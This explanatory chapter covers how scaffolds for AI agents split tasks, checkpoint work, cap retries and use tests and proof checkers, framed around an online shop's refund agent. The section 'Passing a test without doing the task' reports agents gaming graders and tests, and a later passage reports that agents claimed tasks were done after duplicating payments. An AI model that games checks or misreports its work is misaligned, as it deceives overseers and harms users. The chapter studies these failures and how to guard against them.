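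Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the benefit of a fresh start. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They suppose that its error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth as its context fills up, and that each handover to a fresh agent loses something essential about 2% of the time. By their formula, a single agent would almost never get through 100 transactions correctly. A chain of agents that each handle five transactions would succeed 16% of the time, compared with 5% if each handled only one. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the smallest possible step isn't always the best.

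The researchers also tested the idea on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20B. They first measured how much accuracy the model lost as its context grew and how much it lost at a handover. From those measurements, they predicted that agents working in five-step chunks would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than ten transactions. The five-step agents won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The study didn't test ledgers of around ten transactions or fewer, so it doesn't confirm where the advantage begins.

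Stronger models may need less splitting. On the larger versions of Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 did better when it chose how many moves to make in each call than when it made one move per call without voting. But splitting a task well can still help a lot. Anchan and Sen cite a long-context task on which a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while frameworks that split tasks automatically failed.

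### How often to check

MAKER uses voting at every step, but checking several steps at once is more efficient when checks use a lot of resources or errors are rare. If the steps pass, the scaffold saves the current state as a checkpoint. If they fail, the agent redoes all the steps since the last checkpoint.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the best distance between checks. Suppose a task has n steps, each with error rate e, and the scaffold runs a perfect check after every k steps. (Here k is a number of steps, not a lead in votes.) Let c be the cost of a check, measured in model calls. One attempt at a stretch costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the stretch takes (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. There are n/k stretches, which gives a total expected cost of

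T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k)

Frequent checks cost more in themselves, while infrequent ones mean more repeated work. The cost is lowest at

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e)

When checks take little work and errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is close to √(c/e), where c is the work of one check, measured in steps, and e is the chance of an error at each step. A model that makes a quarter as many errors therefore needs checks about half as often. Computer engineers have long used a similar square-root rule, named after Young and Daly, to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress.

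For a 16-step task with a 4.9% error rate and a check that takes one call, the formula for k* gives 3.99, or a check every four steps.

| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch passes | Expected cost in calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34 |
| 2 | 90% | 27 |
| 4 | 82% | 24 |
| 8 | 67% | 27 |
| 16 | 45% | 38 |

Without checks, the agent would make 16 calls and get the whole task right 45% of the time. With a perfect check every four steps, it would always succeed eventually, using about 24.4 calls on average, or 53% more.

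Checkpoints save few calls on the shop's 20-step refunds, assuming a 1% error rate per step and a check that takes one call. A refund takes 24.3 calls on average with checks after steps 10 and 20, and 25.7 with a check only at the end. The difference is much larger on a 100-step task, which takes 122 calls with a check every ten steps and 276 with a single check at the end.

These sums apply only if checking a long stretch takes no more work than checking a short one. If the work grows in proportion to the number of steps checked, long stretches don't reduce the total checking and take more work to redo, so the agent should check every step.

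A scaffold can also combine two kinds of check. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and a 5% error rate. An imperfect check on each step takes 0.2 calls, accepts 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones. A perfect check on a whole stretch of steps takes two calls. Using only the perfect check takes 1.81 calls per step. Using only the imperfect check, twice on every step, takes 1.63 calls per step and still leaves up to a 5% chance of failure. Using the imperfect check once per step and the perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 calls per step and leaves no failures.

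When a check covering several steps fails, it often doesn't show which step was wrong, and redoing all of them wastes good work. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a four-step proof that has an error in its third step. Overlapping checks can narrow down where to restart, because a passed check clears every step it covers. A failed check identifies the faulty step only if other checks have cleared all the other steps it covers. The theory assumes that a check may return no verdict but never returns a wrong one, so it fits proof checkers better than judgments made by a model.

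### Testing checkpoints on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. Each step multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. The model made errors on 4.9% of steps in practice chains, and the researchers used this rate to fix their predictions before running new chains. Without checks, the model got 51 of 100 new chains right, close to the predicted 45%.

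They then used a program as a perfect check and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. The formula correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would use the fewest calls. When a check counted as 1 call, the chains took an average of 24.2 calls, and the formula had predicted 24.4.

In a further test, the researchers compared several ways to reach a 90% success rate, including voting, checking each step and checking stretches of steps. Using a rule they had fixed in advance, they chose to check every four steps. This method failed on 1 chain in 100, about 98% fewer failures than the unchecked chains had. It used an average of 25.2 calls, the fewest of any method that met the target.

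Checking was unusually easy in this task because ordinary code first combined each group of four calculations into a single multiplication and addition. Checking four steps was then about as hard as checking one, and the researchers didn't count the computation this took. Few real tasks allow such a shortcut, and code that can combine the steps could also have computed the answer.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but errors were much more frequent at some points in the chains than at others. An agent that returns to a checkpoint just before a hard step may fail there repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues show that the average number of calls stays within limits as long as the error rate does. For example, if the error rate is always between 2% and 10%, the 16-step task with a check every four steps takes between 21.7 and 30.5 calls on average.

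Their other experiment used school competition problems, in chains of 16 where each problem needed the answer to the one before.

| Method | Chains with the right final answer | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history each time | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, with only the needed answer, and a model check on each result | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

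The perfect score is encouraging but not conclusive. If the first and last methods were equally good, the five chains on which they differed would all favour the same method about one time in 16. The comparison also doesn't show whether the separate calls, the shorter prompts or the checks made the difference, because the methods differ in all three. The single call did well with the least input, which suggests that a strong model makes few errors for a scaffold to fix on chains of this length.

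### Returning to a checkpoint in practice

In these experiments, returning to a checkpoint meant going back to an earlier number or answer. An agent that edits files or fills in web forms also changes its environment, and the scaffold has to undo those changes too. Otherwise, the agent restarts from an earlier point in its record while the files still contain the faulty work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps notes on abandoned attempts so that the agent can try something different. The paper also describes earlier systems with narrower uses, including WebRollback for web browsing and DeltaBox for files and running programs.

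Some actions can't be undone this way. Restoring the shop's database would erase the record of a refund but wouldn't bring the money back. The shop should therefore check the order, the customer and the amount just before the agent sends the refund, even if the formula places the next check several steps later.

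## Retrying until a check passes

Most results on checkpoints assume a check that never accepts wrong work. Real checks make errors, which limit how reliable a retrying agent can become.

In a retry loop, the model produces a result, and the scaffold keeps it if it passes a check. If the result fails, the scaffold prompts the model again, either from scratch or with a note about what went wrong, until a result passes or the loop reaches its attempt limit. The online shop might let its agent calculate a refund up to five times, then hand the case to a clerk if no result passes.

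If the check makes no errors and each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the chance of success within N attempts (pass@N) is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This approaches 100% as N grows. If p is 70%, the chance of success within five attempts is 99.8%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can help. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model of the time, solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56%, more than the 43% that the best system at the time solved with one. But the same tests selected the solutions and graded them, so a faulty solution that passed counted as a success. On a set of maths problems without such tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once in 10,000 attempts on 98% of the problems, but voting and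 scoring models selected it on only about 41%.

### The acceptance ceiling

Suppose a model gets a step right 70% of the time, and a check accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces 700 right results and 300 wrong ones. The check accepts 665 right results and 30 wrong ones, so 95.7% of the accepted results are right. The scaffold retries the other 305, but the same proportions apply to the new attempts, so 95.7% of the results accepted later are also right, and more retries can't raise that figure.

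In general, let T be the share of right work that the check accepts and F the share of wrong work that it accepts. Accepted work is right with probability

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In the example, the check removes 86% of the failures at a single step. An agent that needs 20 such steps in a row would almost never get them all right without the check, and with it still does so only about 41% of the time (0.957²⁰).

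The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that accepted work is right are

p/(1 − p) × T/F

The first factor depends on the model and the second on the check. The table shows the effect of each when T is 95% and retries are unlimited.

| Chance that one attempt is right (p) | Share of wrong work accepted (F) | Accepted work that is right | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 95.7% | 41% |
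| 70% | 5% | 97.8% | 64% |
| 70% | 1% | 99.6% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 98.8% | 79% |
| 99% | 10% | 99.9% | 98% |

To complete 99% of its 20-step refunds with the 70% model, the shop would need a check that accepts only about one in every 900 wrong results.

False acceptances usually do more damage in a retry loop than false rejections, because they leave errors in place, while false rejections lead to another attempt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks, reports error rates for two models that check maths answers. The lenient one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The strict one accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. If the model producing the answers were right 70% of the time, accepted answers would be right 85% of the time with the lenient checker and 98.6% with the strict one. Each accepted answer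 would take about 1.5 and 2.3 attempts respectively. The strict checker's figures come from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

Strictness is less attractive when the scaffold can't retry much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with right work after at most N attempts as

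ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pT + (1 − p)F

Here, s is the chance that an attempt passes the check. In the 70% example, success is 66.5% with one attempt, 87% with two and 95% with five. One attempt with the check does worse than the model's unchecked 70%, because the agent has nothing to submit when the check rejects a correct answer. Iyengar found the same effect in data from a coding agent working on real software bugs. The agent solved 32.5% of the bugs in one attempt, but 25.1% when a model-based check could reject its work.

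### Checking the same work more than once

If a check is too weak, the scaffold can run it several times on the same result. This works very well when the checks err independently. Zhao and colleagues show that, if work must pass every check, each additional check multiplies the odds that accepted work is correct by T/F. For the 70% step, a second independent check raises success over 20 steps from 41% to 91%, and a third raises it to 99%, while the average number of attempts per step rises only from 1.4 to 1.7.

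Correlated errors can remove this benefit completely. Rerunning a test program on the same answer adds nothing if it always returns the same result. A model used as a check may give different results between runs, but a plausible wrong answer tends to pass repeatedly, even when other models check it.

Iyengar analyzes a scaffold that runs k checks and follows the majority. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong work that the majority accepts. Repeating the check raises the ceiling if T_k/F_k is greater than T/F and lowers it if smaller. As k grows, work that passes a single check more than half the time becomes almost certain to pass the majority vote, and the rest becomes almost certain to fail.

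In one of Iyengar's examples, repeating the check and taking the majority result lowers accuracy. In this example, 60% of wrong answers pass a single check three times in four, and the rest pass one time in 20. 90% of right answers always pass, and the rest never do. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%. Both accept 90% of right answers. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

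Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older model. Each check used one of eight other models, chosen at random. On the maths problems of MATH-500, going from one check to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and the success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers passed with at least six of the eight models.

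On GPQA's science questions, nine checks accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones than a single check. This raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the scaffold could choose among 64 attempts, and by 1.2 points when it could choose among four. Repeating the same checkers was therefore worthwhile on these questions, but not on the other kind.

### Why later acceptances are less trustworthy

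The ceiling formula applies to a single task, or to tasks that are all equally hard. In practice, a model solves the easy tasks in its first attempt or two, and the scaffold uses its later attempts on the hard ones. The model is right less often on those, so an answer that passes the check is less likely to be correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They had each model write at least 200 programs per problem and used HumanEval's own tests as the check. They then ran the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+ to find out which accepted programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

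Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the loop. With the values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The check accepts all right programs and 25% of wrong ones. Working through their equations gives the following:

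| Attempt | Chance that the problem is a hard one | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 42% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the scaffold should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

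The experiment gave similar results. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four language models tested. When it did ten times as much harm, the best cap in the mathematical model was zero for almost every language model, which means that the developer would do better not to use them at all. That conclusion depends on how harmful errors are, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for real software projects.

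A low cap also frees attempts for other tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to spend a fixed budget on a long list of problems. One keeps trying each problem until it is solved, and can use up the whole budget on a single hard problem. The other tries every problem once, then returns to the unsolved ones. The paper proves that the second way gets more from the budget as long as the check accepts right work more often than wrong work. The shop's agent should therefore try each of the day's refunds once before retrying any.

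### What newer models change

Newer models are right more often, which raises the success rate that retrying can reach. GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong on Zhao and colleagues' chains of calculations. At that error rate, retrying with a check that accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones would give about 90% success over 20 steps, compared with 41% for the model that gets 70% of steps right.

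But a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar analysed programs from 17 models on HumanEval and found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose steadily with ability. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This fits with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, not the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 17% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

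The ceiling therefore rises more slowly than a model's accuracy alone would suggest, and a developer who changes the model should measure F again. Checks that give a score are easier to adjust than tests that pass or fail. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine did, the number expected by chance.

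False acceptances also remain common with current small models. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) tested two models, Ornith and Gemma, on 72 programming tasks, using one set of tests as the check and another for the final grade. For Ornith, 17 of the 54 first attempts that passed the check failed the final tests, as did 8 of the 15 retries that passed the check. For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13. Only Ornith's results fit the pattern of later acceptances being wrong more often, and the numbers are small. The loop stopped as soon as an attempt passed the check, so further retries could not have corrected these errors.

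### When a retry spoils a right answer

Some scaffolds use the check only to decide which answers to redo, then keep the second answer without checking it. If the check rejects a correct answer, the retry wastes an attempt and can also replace that answer with a wrong one.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) counted how many wrong answers were corrected by retrying, and how many right answers were lost, on 1,319 school maths problems. LLaMA-2-7B-chat got 367 right on its first attempt. A detector that looked for signs of error in the written working flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying all 540 corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the right ones wrong, a net gain of eight that could easily be chance.

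Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that a retry damages. For N flagged answers, the number of right answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

This is positive only if

π > D / (R + D)

In the experiment, R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the detector had to be right about more than 85.9% of the answers it flagged to do better than break even. It was right about 87.6%, which was barely enough.

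The condition would be easy to meet if a retry had the same chance p of success on every problem. R would then equal p and D would equal 1 − p, so the break-even point would be the model's ordinary error rate, and any detector better than random flagging would help. Hegde's model was right on 27.8% of all problems but repaired only 12.3% of its flagged errors, because it was retrying problems it tends to fail. In about two-thirds of its failures, the model had chosen the wrong calculation and carried it out correctly, so there was no false equation to fix.

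Hegde estimates that, with the same number of retries, either a perfect detector or a doubled repair rate would have gained 66 problems. LLaMA-2-7B-chat is very weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably repair more answers and damage fewer. With a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 10%, for example, the break-even point would be only 14%. The break-even condition applies to any model, and a developer can measure both rates on past cases before turning retries on.

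Another safeguard is to keep the old answer unless the new one is clearly better. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) analyses a rule that runs a check eight times on each answer and replaces the old answer only if the new one passes at least five more times than the old one. For the paper's four checking models, the chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one stays below 3% over five rounds. That calculation assumes the repeated checks err independently, which Iyengar's results on MATH-500 make doubtful.

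### Retries that act on the world

Retries are riskier when an action can't be undone. Suppose the shop's agent asks a payment service to refund $40 and the connection times out. The service may never have received the request, or it may have issued the refund and the network lost its reply. In the second case, a retry will pay the customer twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a scaffold that looks before it retries. It works as follows:

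1. The scaffold sends the request with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service ignore a second copy of the same request.
2. If the reply is missing or unclear, the scaffold waits and then looks up whether the action took effect.
3. If it did, the scaffold stops. If the lookup is inconclusive, it waits and looks again. If the action did not take effect, it sends the request again with the same key.

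The researchers ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. They made tools time out, save only part of the data or show out-of-date records, at three different rates, and ran each combination 25 times.

| Task | Faults | Runs with a duplicated action: blind retry | Runs with a duplicated action: look first | Task success: blind retry | Task success: look first |
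|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

At the highest fault level, looking before retrying removed nearly three-quarters of the duplicate actions. The success figures are less informative, because a run could count as successful even if the agent repeated an action. The comparison also favors the new scaffold, since the other agent's instructions were to retry without looking and to leave out the keys.

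In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time. An agent that looked first and never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, and one that looked first and retried if necessary about 72%. Most of the benefit seems to come from looking, and each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

Strong models often check whether an action has already happened before retrying it, even without a special scaffold. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on 25,930 simulated tasks and told most of them to perform each action exactly once. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was slow and took effect after the timeout, they repeated it in 56% of cases, though GPT-6 Astra did best at 25%. When the network delivered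 a request twice, the action was repeated in 74% of cases, because no error appeared and the agents had no reason to check.

Li proves that an agent can't solve the problem of slow requests by checking whether they have arrived. Every lookup gives the same result for a lost request and a delayed one until the delayed one arrives. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend one that is delayed long enough, and the action will happen twice when the original arrives. Waiting longer before resending helps only if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a scaffold that waited an hour still completed only 84% of tasks without a duplicate.

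Idempotency keys work much better because the service can discard the second copy whenever it arrives. In Li's simulation, making keys available for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it on the retry. When the scaffold attached the keys itself, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate.

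Ordinary software can cause the same harm without the model, because many programs automatically resend a request that times out. Adding automatic resending to Li's agents reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn it off for payments or give every copy of a refund request the same key. If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the shop should send an uncertain refund to a clerk. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so the shop can't rely on its agent to report a double payment.

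## Checks made by tools

Tool checks apply a fixed rule to the work itself, so they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did. They range from one-line format checks to systems that verify mathematical proofs, and they differ mainly in how much passing them proves about the work.

| Check | What goes in | What acceptance proves | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or type check | An output or a tool request | It has the right fields and the right kinds of value | Well-formed requests with wrong values |
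| Comparison with a record | A value or database state, and a trusted record of what it should be | The compared values match | Errors in the record, and in anything the check doesn't compare |
| Unit tests | A program, and chosen inputs with their expected results | The program gives the expected results on those inputs | Faults on other inputs, and wrong expectations |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The statement follows from its assumptions in every case | A statement or assumption that doesn't match what people wanted |

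The errors in the last column tend to pass every time, so no number of retries removes them.

### Formats and records

The shop's scaffold can refuse any payment request that lacks an order number, a currency or a positive amount. Similarly, a type check can reject a program that adds a date to a price. These checks take a fraction of a second, so the scaffold can run them on every tool call. They would still accept a refund of $400 when the right amount is $40.

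The scaffold can catch that error by checking the shop's database. Before issuing the refund, it can look up what the customer paid and reject any larger amount. Afterwards, it can compare the database with its expected state, which has one refund of $40, a closed ticket and no other changes. Without the last condition, the check would accept a run that also overwrote the customer's address.

Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key often reject correct answers when the same value can be written in several forms. *Checking the Checkers* collects measurements of these programs. On maths questions, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86–93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of the right answers. In a separate sample of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected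 because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Results also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

The shop can avoid most of this by storing amounts in cents and dates in one format. But it can't assume the record is right. The same review cites a sample of database-query problems in which 62% had annotation errors.

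### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the shop refunds the full price up to and including the 30th day after delivery, and an agent writes this function:

```
def refund(price, days_since_delivery):
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
        return price
    return 0
```

One of the shop's two tests checks that a $40 item returned after 10 days gets a $40 refund, and the other checks that the same item returned after 45 days gets no refund. The function passes both tests but wrongly gives no refund for any item returned on day 30.

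Random testing is a slow way to find this fault. If the number of days in each test is chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 99, 100 tests miss day 30 about 37% of the time. It takes about 300 tests to bring that down to 5%, while a tester who thinks of the deadline needs only one. Similarly, 21 programs passed Knight and Leveson's 200 random entry tests but later failed.

Published test suites have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded the test suite 80-fold for HumanEval, the set of short Python problems. On MBPP, another set of short programs, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one group of samples that a larger suite rejected. Only about half of those samples were wrong on inspection, so the larger suite also made mistakes.

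In a harsher experiment, an automated attacker searched for faulty fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% it needed only one attempt. These figures measure how many tasks have tests that can be exploited, not how often an ordinary agent's faulty fix passes them.

A model can write the missing tests, but in the same work 61.9% of model-written tests wrongly rejected the known correct fix. A developer who generates tests this way should at least run them on code known to work.

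### The gap between specification and intent

A third test, for day 30, would expose the fault in the refund function. Suppose a customer used a $10 voucher and paid $30 for the $40 item. The corrected function refunds $40. If the tests also expect the full price because whoever wrote them didn't think about vouchers, the function passes all of them and the shop loses $10.

A specification is what someone has written down for the check to use, such as a set of tests, a list of database fields or a mathematical statement. The intent is what that person would have asked for after thinking through every case. A check can confirm only that the work meets the specification. Adding more tests of the same kind makes the check more likely to catch the day 30 fault, but it doesn't help with the voucher problem until someone notices that the rule itself is incomplete.

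A software project's tests leave out much of what its maintainers want, such as readable code that follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other parts. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review agents' fixes as if deciding whether to add them to their projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted to account for maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes that their projects had adopted.

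If half of the passing code is unacceptable, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks produces usable code on about 30%. The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. They also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, and some of the rejected fixes probably needed only small changes. Even so, a software company that uses only the tests to measure how well its check works will badly underestimate how much unacceptable work gets through.

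### Passing a test without doing the task

Some wrong work passes by accident, as the refund function did. An agent can also game a test by satisfying the check without doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when scripts graded agents' use of tools, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models. One set of logic puzzles asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels. One model produced the expected labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

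Training can push the rate much higher. In one experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini was trained with a grader it could alter. By the end, it gamed the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, scores on leaky tests rose by 8.37 points during training, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. These rates are a poor guide to the behavior of an agent in use, because its model no longer changes in response to what passes.

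A retry loop can still favour gaming, because it stops at the first result that passes. Suppose an agent can't solve a task but games the test in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the loop has a 40% chance of accepting a fake solution within ten attempts. Like other false acceptances, these fake solutions are concentrated among the hardest tasks.

The developer should set permissions so that the agent can't edit its tests. The developer can also keep a second set of tests that the agent never sees and run it once, after the loop has finished. A much lower pass rate on the second set is a warning that the agent may have gamed the first, but it can also come from ordinary mistakes that the first set missed. The second set is no longer an independent measure if the loop uses it to decide when to retry.

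### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a precise mathematical statement and a proof, and tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing both. A proof can cover every possible input, while a unit test tries only one. The shop could ask for a proof that the refund function returns the full price up to and including day 30 and nothing afterwards. The faulty version would have no valid proof because it breaks this rule on day 30.

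Proof checkers are unusually well suited to checking the work of unreliable models. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Only a small part of the checker has to be correct, and mathematicians and programmers can study it closely. Brown and colleagues found that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, could beat a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o when given many attempts at Lean proofs.

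Proof checkers are programs and can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let an invalid proof through. But the post treats the theorem's statement as the first thing to examine. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that leaves out the word "positive" compiles and looks fine to a casual reader, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

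That slip does limited harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the mistake gets noticed. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat's own methods could handle, an agent could prove it easily. The checker would rightly accept the proof, even though it wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Both kinds of error are common in practice. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings. Some statements were so empty that any proof would do, and others were impossible to prove. The review also cites a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then proves them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right. The errors in the other 15.5% probably came from the translation rather than the proof checking.

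A good safeguard for a proof of a famous theorem is to check its statement against an existing version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts maintain. Running the check took some effort because the proof was 13 million lines long. The Xena blog's author ran out of memory before borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

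Newer or more specialised results may have no such reference. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena suggests that the existence of the proof is the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The proof is good evidence against careless errors, but weaker evidence against definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

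### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes.

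According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is too little evidence to show that Lean keeps errors out. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have landed among them more often than not. How Lean works is a better reason for confidence, because a sign error that invalidated a step would have stopped a formal version of that step from passing.

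A paper can come with valid Lean code and still have an unchecked main result, though. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI published the code it had, some of it for intermediate results, and didn't claim that it covered every main theorem. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" on the front page could easily assume that the main result was checked, and a scaffold that accepts any manuscript whose code compiles could accept one whose main result wasn't.

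The scaffold for an agent that produces proofs needs two checks. One runs the proof, and the other compares the theorem it proves with a statement fixed before the agent began. Without the second check, a retry loop can end with a valid proof of an easier theorem.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proof checking has also become practical for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

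The project began with fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already ran on the libraries. Such tests feed a program many generated inputs and check whether it crashes. Claude turned them into formal specifications and then proved that the program would not crash on any input up to a size limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports roughly 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs use Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

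While trying to prove that software libraries could not crash, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that extensive fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overrun a block of memory. These bugs are probably the project's clearest evidence that attempting a proof can expose faults that testing misses.

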